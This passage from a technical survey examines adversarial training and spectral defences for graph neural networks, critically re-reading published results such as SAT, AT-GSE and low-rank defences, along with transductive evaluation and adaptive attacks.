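3. Move every feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the total change to $\pm\varepsilon$.
4. Move the edge variables along their gradient, keep the largest values up to the permitted number of flips, and set the rest to 0.
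5. After the last step, sample a real graph from the edge variables.

Step 4 is simpler than the 2019 projection. Given scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and a budget of one flip, step 4 leaves 0.9, 0 and 0. The outer minimisation combines the loss on the attacked molecules, the clean loss, and the disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions, with smaller weights on the last two. The first 30 epochs use clean data only.

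The tests covered seven datasets of molecular properties. The attacker could flip bonds, up to 40% of the number in the molecule, and change features by up to 0.8. The table gives the average ROC-AUC in per cent, where 50 is chance.

| Fine-tuning method | Edge attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| AdapterGNN (ordinary, small added modules) | 65.1 | 58.5 |
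| AGP | 72.4 | 68.9 |

AGP had the best average under both attacks, though on SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, it led the next-best method by only 0.6 points under the joint attack. All five baselines were ordinary fine-tuning methods, so the gains support adversarial fine-tuning in general but don't show whether attacking edges and features together is better than attacking only one of them.

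The threat model is also hard to interpret for molecules. An average molecule in the BACE dataset has about 37 bonds, so the attacker could flip around 15. The result would usually be an impossible molecule or a different one, and the original label might no longer be correct.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that, for any change to edges and features, some set of prompts cancels it exactly. The proof inverts the adjacency matrix with self-loops, which is not always possible. For two connected atoms, every entry of this matrix can be 1, so both atoms receive the same sum whatever the prompts are. If the attacker added that bond, no prompt could make the atoms different again. Even where the inverse exists, the right prompts depend on the attack, which is unknown at test time.

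### Other recent ways to choose the edges

Some newer methods train a second network to choose the edge changes. *ADEdgeDrop* (2024) only removes edges, as random dropping does, but it chooses them with an adversarially trained edge predictor. It first converts the graph into a line graph, in which every original edge becomes a node, so choosing which edges to keep becomes a classification task.

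*AdvSynGNN* (2026) uses a generator that produces random structural changes $\Delta$, and defines the risk as

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A+\Delta;x),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde A$ is the model's adjacency matrix and $\mathcal U$ contains every change that the generator can produce. As in the image objective, each example gets its own worst case. The objective is only as demanding as the generator, because a harmful change that the generator never produces is outside $\mathcal U$.

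In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) choose changes to the adjacency matrix that raise both the loss and the sum of a selected range of the matrix's singular values. They had observed that this sum grows as edge attacks get stronger. Their method, AT-GSE, takes a gradient step on the matrix, adds a constant to the selected singular values, and rebuilds the matrix. The rebuilt matrix generally has fractional entries throughout, so it is not a graph within the objective's edge budget.

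The Citeseer comparison below excluded test nodes from the training graph and used no self-training. The attack was LRBCD with a 25% budget. LRBCD is an efficient edge attack that also limits changes at each node. APPNP and GPRGNN are graph networks that spread predictions over several steps along the edges, and GPRGNN also learns how much weight to give each step.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Drop |
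|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Ordinary | 70.9 | 56.0 | 14.9 |
| | Against LRBCD | 72.0 | 57.8 | 14.2 |
| | AT-GSE | 74.0 | 65.2 | 8.7 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 59.6 | 45.1 | 14.6 |
| | Against LRBCD | 59.4 | 53.8 | 5.6 |
| | AT-GSE | 72.9 | 67.9 | 5.1 |

For APPNP, AT-GSE substantially reduced the damage from the attack. For GPRGNN, it beat LRBCD training by 14 points under attack, but it also led by 13.5 points on the clean graph, so most of its lead under attack comes from better ordinary accuracy. The test set contained only about 210 nodes, so each node accounts for about half a point.

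*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) extends relaxed edge attacks to graph transformers and trains the models against them. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains a separate model, the purifier, to repair the graph. The training examples are graphs damaged by adding random edges, masking others and changing the weights of those that remain. The purifier learns to predict the difference between the damaged and original adjacency matrices. This training doesn't search for worst-case changes, so, as with edge dropping, the protection depends on how well random damage prepares the purifier for deliberate attacks.

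## Perturbing the graph's eigenvalues and eigenvectors

An edge is either present or absent, so it is awkward to perturb by gradient. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the normalised adjacency matrix hold the same information as the matrix and can change by any amount. In *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) proposed perturbing these instead of the edges during training. Their method, SAT, also discards most of the eigenvalues, and that simpler step accounts for most of the protection they measured.

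### The eigendecomposition

An eigenvector of $\hat A$ is a pattern of values across the nodes that message passing only rescales. In symbols, $\hat A u=\lambda u$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ such patterns at right angles to one another, and together they rebuild the matrix:

$$\hat A = U\Lambda U^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. (Li and colleagues call $\hat A$ the normalized Laplacian.)

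The three-node graph a–b–c has these three patterns. Its nodes have features 1, 0 and −2. The last column shows how much each pattern contributes to node a's score after two layers.

| Eigenvalue | Value at a | Value at b | Value at c | Part of a's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.655 | 0.535 | −0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 0.375 |
| −0.167 | 0.463 | −0.756 | 0.463 | −0.006 |

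The parts add up to the familiar 0.083. Two layers multiply each pattern by its eigenvalue squared, so the last pattern hardly matters. Dropping it gives a rank-2 approximation of the graph and a score of 0.089. In general, the rank-$r$ approximation keeps $r$ eigenvalues and their eigenvectors:

$$\hat A_r=U_r\Lambda_rU_r^\top.$$

If the kept eigenvalues are the largest in absolute value, no other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $\hat A$ in total squared difference. Li and colleagues keep the largest eigenvalues and write that none can be negative. But the table includes a negative eigenvalue, −0.167, and their rule would not give the closest approximation on a graph with large negative eigenvalues.

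The approximation also gives weight to unconnected pairs of nodes, such as 0.036 for the pair a–c in the three-node graph. On a large graph nearly every pair receives some small weight, and *GARNET* (2022) notes that the resulting dense matrices limit the use of low-rank defences on such graphs. Keeping $U_r$ and $\Lambda_r$ as separate factors avoids storing the dense matrix.

### How edge changes move the eigenvalues

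When a symmetric matrix changes by a small amount $\Delta_A$, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors move by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda_i\approx u_i^\top\Delta_Au_i,\qquad \Delta u_i\approx\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{u_j^\top\Delta_Au_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,u_j.$$

*A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Bamieh, 2020) derives these standard formulas. Li and colleagues print the eigenvector formula with $u_j^\top\Delta_Au_j$ in the numerator, which is almost certainly a misprint.

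A graph of two connected nodes is enough to show the error. With self-loops, each node has two edges, so every entry of $\hat A$ is 0.5. The eigenvalues are 1, with eigenvector (0.707, 0.707), and 0, with eigenvector (0.707, −0.707). If the first diagonal entry rises to 0.6 and the second falls to 0.4, the standard formula moves the top eigenvector to (0.778, 0.636), close to the exact (0.773, 0.634). The printed formula leaves it unchanged. The error does not affect the experiments, because SAT's training algorithm never uses the formula. The formula only motivates the method, by linking changes in edges to changes in eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

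The link is approximate even with the right indices, since flipping an edge is not a small change. For the three-node graph, the formula does well on one edit and badly on another:

| Original eigenvalue | Add a–c, estimate | Add a–c, true | Remove a–b, estimate | Remove a–b, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.750 | 1 |
| −0.167 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.257 | 0 |

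The eigenvector formula also has a problem when two eigenvalues are close, because it divides by their difference. Bamieh shows that when they are equal, the expansion works only for a particular choice of eigenvectors, and that choice depends on the perturbation.

### The low-rank defence

SAT builds on an earlier defence that doesn't use adversarial training. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, noticed that NETTACK mostly alters the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. (For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.) So they replaced the attacked adjacency and feature matrices with rank-10 approximations and trained a GCN on those.

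Their explanation is that the edits around one target form a star, and a star of $n$ edges has a largest singular value of $\sqrt n$. For a paper with four citations, NETTACK's usual budget is six changes, which gives 2.45. If the graph's tenth singular value is larger than that, they argue, a rank-10 approximation will discard the edits. Few nodes have enough edges to be exceptions; in Citeseer, fewer than 1% have more than 20.

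The defence truncates the sum of the graph and the edits, but the argument depends on truncating the edits separately. An edit that resembles one of the graph's dominant patterns can therefore survive. Entezari and colleagues tested this themselves with an attack called LowBlow, which takes NETTACK's edits and replaces their leading singular values and vectors with the graph's own. The table gives the percentage of target nodes classified correctly after training on each graph.

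| Training graph | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, rank 10 | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83 | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| NETTACK | 2 | 64 | 1 | 59 |
| LowBlow | 5 | 31 | 6 | 35 |

LowBlow roughly halves the accuracy that the defence had preserved. It also visibly distorts the distribution of node degrees. When Entezari and colleagues allowed only edits that preserved this distribution, the changes moved back to the small singular values. They concluded that their defence can remove unnoticeable attacks. However, they used only one definition of "noticeable" and tested modified NETTACK edits, and did not search for the most harmful edges that survive truncation.

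*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) describes the defence as too weak against sophisticated attacks on the whole graph, because truncation happens separately from training. An alternative, Pro-GNN, learns a low-rank graph and the model's weights together, but it takes a lot of computation because it must process the matrix's singular values throughout training.

### Spectral Adversarial Training

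SAT combines truncation with adversarial perturbations of what remains:

1. Before training, compute the $r$ largest eigenvalues of $\hat A$ and their eigenvectors. This happens only once.
2. Run the network with $U_r\Lambda_rU_r^\top$ in place of $\hat A$, and compute the loss on the labelled nodes.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient of that loss for the eigenvectors and for the eigenvalues.
4. Rescale each gradient to a fixed length to get the perturbations.
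5. Run the network once with the perturbed eigenvectors and once with the perturbed eigenvalues, and compute the loss against the true labels each time.
6. Add these two losses to the original one, take one gradient step on the weights, and return to step 2.

The perturbations in step 4 are

$$\delta_U=\varepsilon_1\frac{\nabla_U L}{\|\nabla_U L\|_2},\qquad \delta_\Lambda=\varepsilon_2\frac{\nabla_\Lambda L}{\|\nabla_\Lambda L\|_2},$$

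and the outer minimisation lowers

$$L(U,\Lambda)+\alpha\,L(U+\delta_U,\Lambda)+\beta\,L(U,\Lambda+\delta_\Lambda).$$

Li and colleagues kept 30 eigenvalues on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and 150 on Pubmed. They set both budgets, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, to 0.1 and both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 0.5, and trained for 100 epochs. They describe the added losses as smoothing, but the losses use true labels, so SAT is closer to ordinary than to virtual adversarial training. SAT computes each perturbation in a single step, as the fast gradient sign method does, but keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

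The three-node graph shows how an eigenvalue step can hurt the model. Suppose node a is the only labelled node and its correct class is the positive one. At rank 2, node a's score is

$$-0.286\,\lambda_1^2+1.5\,\lambda_2^2,$$

which equals 0.089 for eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5. The attacker wants a lower score. A gradient step of length 0.1 raises the first eigenvalue to 1.036 and lowers the second to 0.407. The score falls to −0.058, and node a changes class.

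### Whether the perturbed matrices are graphs

The two-node graph makes it easy to see what such steps do to the matrix. Its second eigenvalue is 0, so a rank-1 approximation reproduces it exactly. Lowering the top eigenvalue from 1 to 0.9 changes every entry from 0.5 to 0.45:

$$0.9\begin{pmatrix}0.707\\0.707\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.45\\0.45&0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

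Shifting the eigenvector by (0.1, −0.1) instead gives (0.807, 0.607), and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.49\\0.49&0.37\end{pmatrix}.$$

(This shift has length 0.14, slightly more than SAT's budget allows.)

Neither matrix comes from a real graph, even if edges can have any positive weight. The top eigenvalue of a normalised adjacency matrix is always 1, but theirs are 0.9 and 1.02. Two nodes joined by an unweighted edge give 0.5 everywhere, and two unconnected nodes give 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, use the fact that the top eigenvalue is fixed and that its eigenvector depends only on the node degrees.

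Rescaling the shifted eigenvector to length 1 would fix the eigenvalue. The result would match a weighted graph in which one node's self-loop is about three times as heavy as the other's, whereas a GCN gives every node a self-loop of weight 1. SAT neither rescales the eigenvectors nor keeps them orthogonal.

Some eigenvalue changes do resemble edge changes. In the three-node graph, adding a link of weight 1/7 between a and c lowers the second eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.4. But a citation has weight 0 or 1, and adding the link at full weight lowers that eigenvalue to 0.

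SAT's perturbations are also small compared with real edits. If $\varepsilon_1$ limits the perturbation's total length across the whole eigenvector matrix, a step of 0.1 changes $\hat A_r$ by at most 0.21 (the square root of the summed squared changes). Deleting one citation between two papers with four citations each changes $\hat A$ by at least 0.28. Truncation would remove part of that change, so the change that reaches the model may be smaller. Still, SAT's perturbation set has no clear relation to a limit on the number of changed edges, and a model trained on it isn't guaranteed to withstand even one changed citation.

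### Accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test nodes in each of four citation graphs, using NETTACK and a version of PGD adapted to single targets. Both attacks changed the target's own edges at test time, with a budget equal to its degree. On Cora, the ordinary GCN's accuracy on the attacked nodes was 5.3% under NETTACK and 7.0% under PGD. With SAT, accuracy was 69.5% and 69.6%, respectively.

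They also trained a version with both adversarial weights set to 0, which leaves only the low-rank approximation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Graph | Model | Clean | NETTACK | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Ordinary GCN | 86.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| | Low rank only | 78.3 | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| | SAT | 84.7 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary GCN | 86.0 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| | Low rank only | 77.4 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
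| | SAT | 86.2 | 70.3 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer | Ordinary GCN | 71.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| | Low rank only | 67.9 | 65.1 | 61.4 |
| | SAT | 73.2 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| Pubmed | Ordinary GCN | 85.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| | Low rank only | 79.8 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| | SAT | 85.5 | 82.0 | 75.8 |

On Cora, truncation alone provides 61 of the 64 points that SAT gains under NETTACK, and 49 of the 63 points under PGD. The adversarial losses add 3.0 points under NETTACK and 13.5 under PGD. They also raise clean accuracy by 6.4 points, which reverses most of the drop caused by truncation.

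That last gain matters for interpreting the others. Under NETTACK, the low-rank model's accuracy on Cora falls by 11.8 points from its clean level, and SAT's falls by 15.2. So the adversarial losses raised clean accuracy but did not reduce the damage from NETTACK. Under PGD, the drop shrinks from 22.2 points to 15.1, so about half of the 13.5-point gain is reduced damage and the rest is higher clean accuracy.

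The results look less favourable on the other three graphs. SAT loses 0.7 to 6.3 points more accuracy than the low-rank model under NETTACK, and only 0.3 to 1.5 points less under PGD. In this experiment, adversarial training mostly restores the clean accuracy lost to truncation rather than adding resistance to attack. That is still useful, since a defence that lowers clean accuracy by 8 points is hard to recommend.

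It is also unclear whether the repair needs adversarial perturbations, because the ablation doesn't test random shifts of the same length. Random shifts could do about as well here. With PerturbEmbedding, the hidden-layer method from Yang and colleagues, random noise did about as well as a trained attacker on clean graphs.

The results may make SAT look slightly better than it is, because Li and colleagues used NETTACK both to choose the model's settings and to test it. They varied the rank, the budgets and the weights, and chose values that balanced clean accuracy against accuracy under NETTACK. Raising the rank keeps more eigenvalues, which gives the model more detail about the graph but also lets more of the attack through. In these experiments, robustness on Cora clearly declined above a rank of about 90.

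### What an adaptive test would need

The main weakness of these results is that both attacks used an ordinary GCN as the surrogate. An attacker looking for the edges that most harm a full-rank GCN has no reason to avoid edges that truncation will discard, and may use most of the budget on them. Li and colleagues call PGD an adaptive attack, but they did not adapt it to SAT. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that researchers who say they tested a graph defence with PGD almost never run PGD on the defence itself.

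Simply running PGD on SAT would not be enough either. The attacker would need the gradient of the loss with respect to each edge, and that gradient passes through the eigendecomposition. By the eigenvector formula, if two eigenvalues differ by 0.001, a change of 0.001 in the matrix can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle, so the gradient is unstable and points in unhelpful directions. If the attack failed for this reason, SAT would look more robust than it is.

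Mujkanovic and colleagues found a way around the problem for the low-rank defence. They noticed that the leading eigenvectors have a few large entries, and that changes involving those nodes tend to survive truncation. So they kept the truncated clean graph fixed and multiplied each edge change by a weight that estimates how much of it would survive:

$$(A+\delta A)_r\approx A_r+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}u_ku_k^\top.$$

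The matrix $P$ projects onto the kept eigenvectors. This substitute has well-behaved gradients, and the attacker uses it only to choose which edges to change. The final test runs the real defence on the altered graph. The attacks that worked best added links to high-degree nodes, and accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with 2% of edges changed.

The same idea should carry over to SAT, but SAT truncates the matrix after adding self-loops and dividing by degrees, so the weights would have to come from $\hat A$ and account for how each edit rescales neighbouring edges. In the three-node graph at rank 2, the weights computed from $\hat A$ are 0.79 for the pair a–c and 0.61 for the other two pairs, so an attacker would favour adding a–c.

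A thorough test would also include an attack that needs no gradients. For a single target, Mujkanovic and colleagues try every possible edge change at the target and its neighbours on the defended model, keep the most harmful one, and repeat. The test could also use the attack in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021), which selects real edges that move the Laplacian's eigenvalues as far as possible. NETTACK barely changes the large eigenvalues that SAT keeps, so it is a weak test of how well SAT resists changes to them.

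Independent evidence on SAT is scarce. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study, partly because they considered it an open question whether it helps against changed edges. Liu and colleagues list SAT among the methods developed in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are already in the graph during training. SAT therefore perturbs eigenvectors that were computed with the test nodes included. A new node changes the matrix and requires a new decomposition.

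### Other ways to use the spectrum in training

AT-GSE, from Liu and colleagues, also perturbs the spectrum during training, by adding a constant to a band of singular values. To choose the constant, they use an inequality that limits how far an edge budget can move the singular values. If an attack changes at most $\Delta$ entries of an $n\times n$ adjacency matrix, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\sigma_k(A+E)-\sigma_k(A)\big)^2\le\Delta,$$

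where $E$ is the matrix of changes. This suggests a shift of at most $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$ per singular value. With 5% of edges changed on the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, that comes to about 0.45. Tying the shift to an edge budget is an improvement on SAT's arbitrary 0.1. But the inequality works in only one direction: every permitted set of edge changes satisfies it, while a shift that satisfies it need not correspond to any set of edge changes.

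Mafi and colleagues use the spectrum to find the worst feature perturbation without a search. They remove the ReLU from an $L$-layer GCN, so that a change $\Delta_X$ in the features moves the class scores by $\hat A^L\Delta_XW$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. If the squared entries of $\Delta_X$ may add up to at most $\gamma$, the change that moves the scores furthest is

$$\Delta_X^\star=\sqrt\gamma\;v_1w_1^\top.$$

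The vector $v_1$ is the top eigenvector of $\hat A$, and the entries of $v_1$ are proportional to the square roots of the node degrees. The vector $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ stretches most. With self-loops counted, nodes a and c in the three-node graph would each receive two sevenths of the budget and node b would receive three sevenths, whatever the features and labels are.

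Their training method, SepAT, penalises movement of the output along this one direction, so a formula replaces the inner search. Mafi and colleagues report that on Cora and Citeseer, SepAT recovers a substantial part of the accuracy lost to their own attack, which is built from the same formula. However, the formula finds the direction that moves the scores most, which is not always the direction that pushes the most nodes into a wrong class, so an attacker who uses the labels could choose a different one.

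*LapDDPM* (2025) applies a min-max objective to graphs built from single-cell biological data. It changes the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ in proportion to the product of their entries in the Laplacian's principal eigenvector, then trains an encoder to be robust to the change. Because it perturbs edge weights, the result is still a weighted graph. Its gradient formula is rough, however. With degrees held fixed, the true gradient has the opposite sign, because the Laplacian subtracts the adjacency matrix, and it includes a division by degrees that the formula omits.

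Spectral perturbations are more common in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by making its representations of two altered copies of a graph agree. *Spectral Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (Lin, Chen and Wang, 2022) chooses the edge changes that most alter the graph's spectrum, and reports better representations and some robustness to attack. This is close to the inner maximisation in adversarial training, but it maximises spectral change instead of the model's loss. *Spectral Feature Augmentation for Graph Contrastive Learning and Beyond* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the learned features instead of the edges. It stops a power iteration after one or two steps, which evens out the features' singular values and adds noise to those values without changing the singular vectors.

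Researchers disagree about whether to make spectral variation large or small. *AS-GCL* (2025) chooses edge changes that keep it small, while Lin and colleagues choose ones that make it large. *Spectral-Aware Augmentation for Enhanced Graph Representation Learning* (2023) points out that searching for the right changes can also be slow, since the candidates include every possible altered graph.

The spectrum may not be the reason these methods work. *Rethinking Spectral Augmentation for Contrast-based Graph Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) took graphs produced by the method of Lin and colleagues and randomly changed a very small share of their edges, which made their spectra very different. Training on the altered graphs preserved the method's benefit and in some cases increased it. The experiment concerns contrastive learning and is not direct evidence about SAT, but SAT's evaluation lacks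 this kind of control.

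## Robustness or memorisation: how the gains were measured

In most of the tests of adversarial training described so far, the graph that the model trained on already contained the test nodes and their true edges. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graphs, including those on GraphAT, LAT-GCN, SAT and the PGD training of 2019, and all eight used this set-up. They argue that it lets a model score as perfectly robust to changed edges without having learned to resist them.

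### Transductive and inductive tests

A transductive test uses the same graph for training and testing. Of its $n$ nodes, $m$ are labelled, and the task is to label the rest. During training the model has access to every node, feature and edge, and lacks only the test labels. In Cora, a typical case, the model trains on 140 labels and the whole citation network.

In an inductive test, the model has to classify nodes that arrive after training, with their own features and edges. A bank that gains customers every day, for example, needs a fraud detector that can do this.

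Let $\ell_{0/1}$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The number of errors under an evasion attack is then

$$\text{transductive:}\quad \max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big),$$

$$\text{inductive:}\quad \mathbb E_{G'}\Big[\max_{\tilde G'\in\mathcal B(G')}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G')_i,y_i\big)\Big].$$

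The first line contains only the training graph $G$ and altered versions of it. In the second line, $G'$ is a larger graph grown from $G$, $\mathcal I$ is the set of new nodes, and the average is over all the ways the graph might have grown.

Gosch and colleagues make an ordinary benchmark inductive by removing 10% of the nodes and their edges from the graph to use as a test set. They train on the remaining graph, which also excludes the validation nodes, then put the test nodes back before attacking.

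### Why a stored graph passes the test

The argument against transductive tests has three premises:

1. The test nodes and their true edges are in the training graph.
2. Between training and testing, nobody but the attacker changes the graph.
3. The attacker is free to change nothing, so the clean graph belongs to the perturbation set.

Any trained model could keep a copy of the training graph and, at test time, run on that copy instead of the graph it receives. By the first premise, the copy contains everything needed to classify the test nodes. By the second, the graph it receives differs from the copy only by the attacker's changes. The model's predictions therefore never change, and its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy under every attack and at every budget.

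In Xu and colleagues' test on Cora, the adversarially trained model had an error of 22.0% on the attacked graph. Their ordinary GCN would have kept its clean error of 18.2% if it had used a stored copy of the clean graph.

The third premise leads to a stronger result. Since the attacker may do nothing, no model can make fewer errors in the worst case than on the clean graph. Write $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the two error counts, $\theta^*$ for the weights with the fewest clean errors, and $\tilde f$ for a model with a stored graph. Then

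$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

The stored graph therefore solves the otherwise hard min-max problem, and adversarial training could at best equal it. Unlike the first result, this second one assumes that the trainer has found $\theta^*$, which nobody can do reliably without the test labels.

The trick stops working when new nodes arrive. Suppose a fourth node, d, with feature 0.5, joins the three-node graph a–b–c by an edge to a. The same two-layer model gives d a positive score, 0.548. If an attacker then adds a false edge from d to c, the score drops to −0.056. The stored graph has no entry for d, so it can't show that d–a is genuine and d–c is false. Ignoring both edges would mean classifying every new node from its features alone. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network without citations reached only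 55.1%.

The argument applies only to evasion attacks, because a poisoning attacker alters the graph before training and the model would store the damaged version. It also doesn't apply to gains in clean accuracy, such as those of FLAG or batch virtual adversarial training, because measuring them involves no attacker.

### What self-training contributes

The 2019 experiments on PGD training also contained an ingredient that is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues first trained a GCN in the ordinary way and used it to predict a label for every unlabelled node. They then trained a second GCN adversarially on the true and the predicted labels together:

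$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big)\Big\}.$$

The first model, with weights $\theta'$, makes its predictions $f_{\theta'}(G)$ on the clean graph. In a transductive test, these predictions cover the test nodes. The second sum still uses them as targets while the attack damages the graph, so the model being trained receives information about the clean graph even though the true test labels stay hidden.

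To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training alone, with self-training alone, and with both. The training attack was PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness, and adding adversarial training helped only slightly. Adversarial training alone could leave the GCN less robust than normal training. They found the same pattern with other architectures, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer.

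This comparison casts doubt on the 2019 result, but it does not distinguish between two possible problems. Self-training may help because it leaks information about the test nodes, in which case the gain would vanish in an inductive test. Or it may make models more robust in general, in which case the gain is real but was wrongly attributed to adversarial training.

The next table, with figures from the appendix to the same paper, helps to separate the two. It gives a GCN's accuracy on new nodes, in per cent. The adversarial training and the evaluation both used the PR-BCD attack, a version of PGD that saves memory by working on a random block of node pairs at a time.

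| Graph | Edges changed | Ordinary | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10% | 59.1 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| | 25% | 44.1 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 57.4 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| | 25% | 38.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 51.7 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| | 25% | 38.0 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| Pubmed | 10% | 54.0 | 58.1 | 59.0 |
| | 25% | 39.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 |

Self-training adds 2.9 to 7.5 points here, although the first model was trained without the test nodes, so leakage can't fully explain the gains. Self-training seems to make a GCN somewhat more robust, perhaps because it spreads the training signal over the whole graph instead of 20 nodes per class.

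Adding adversarial training to self-training changes accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.4 points, and most of these differences are within the noise of three data splits. It helps a little more when the attacker is also limited at each node. When trained on and tested against that attack, the GCN gained between 0.3 and 3.6 points over self-training alone. Some more flexible models gain much more, but the conclusion from the transductive tests mostly holds for the GCN, which most of the earlier papers used.

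The table has no column for adversarial training alone. The closest substitute is the result on ogbn-arxiv, where self-training adds nothing because every training node already has a label. On that graph, adversarial training raised APPNP's accuracy from 52.4% to 56.5% when the attacker changed 5% of edges under per-node limits, but lowered its clean accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2%. The gain is modest and comes with a real loss in clean accuracy, but it can be attributed to adversarial training alone.

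### Whether a trained network really memorises

An obvious objection is that the theorem about the stored graph concerns an artificial model and may have little to do with the networks that researchers train. Nobody proposes a model that stores the graph, and a GCN's weights don't contain a copy of the edges.

Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance, by the 2019 recipe, including self-training, but raised the training budget to 100% of the edges. On Cora, its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% when PGD could change as many edges as the graph contains. The most harmful of four attacks reduced it to 80.6%. The worst drop was from 81.8% to 80.9% on Cora-ML and from 71.8% to 71.0% on Citeseer. A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly.

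GPRGNN did this without storing any edges. It can reduce the weight it gives a node's neighbours and learn to map a paper's words directly to its predicted label. The 1,433 word indicators make a paper fairly easy to recognise. Every test paper appeared in training with a predicted label attached, so the network only had to recall that label.

A network that barely uses citations would not normally come near 82% clean accuracy on Cora after training on 140 labels. Kipf and Welling's 55.1% suggests as much, though their test set was different, so the comparison is rough. The extra information must have come from the predicted labels, which the first model produced using the clean citations.

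The objection is half right. The 2019 gains for the GCN were probably not memorisation in this sense, because a GCN can't ignore its edges and was clearly still vulnerable to attack. But we can't tell from a transductive score whether a model copes with false edges or ignores edges and recalls memorised answers. This problem gets worse as models become more flexible, and flexible models are the ones that look best after adversarial training.

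In practice, if a graph is fixed and its owner has a trusted copy, the owner can use that copy and does not need adversarial training. Robustness to evasion matters in the inductive case, where the graph keeps changing for legitimate reasons and an attacker's edits are hard to tell apart from the legitimate ones.

### Attacks built for the defence

A test can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacks are too weak. This happened first in research on images, where defences looked strong against standard attacks until other researchers wrote attacks tailored to each defence and broke most of them. One such study defeated seven of the nine defences it examined.

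Mujkanovic and colleagues brought the same scrutiny to graphs. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. They then picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
- SVD-GCN is the low-rank defence of Entezari and colleagues.
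- Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph along with the weights.
- GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.
- RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions.
- GRAND trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features deleted at random.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted average over neighbours with something close to a median.

Their procedure starts with checks that need little compute, such as trying edits that worked on a related model, and then moves on to gradient attacks on the defended model. If a component of the defence makes the gradient unstable or zero, the attacker searches with a substitute, as in the attack on the low-rank defence.

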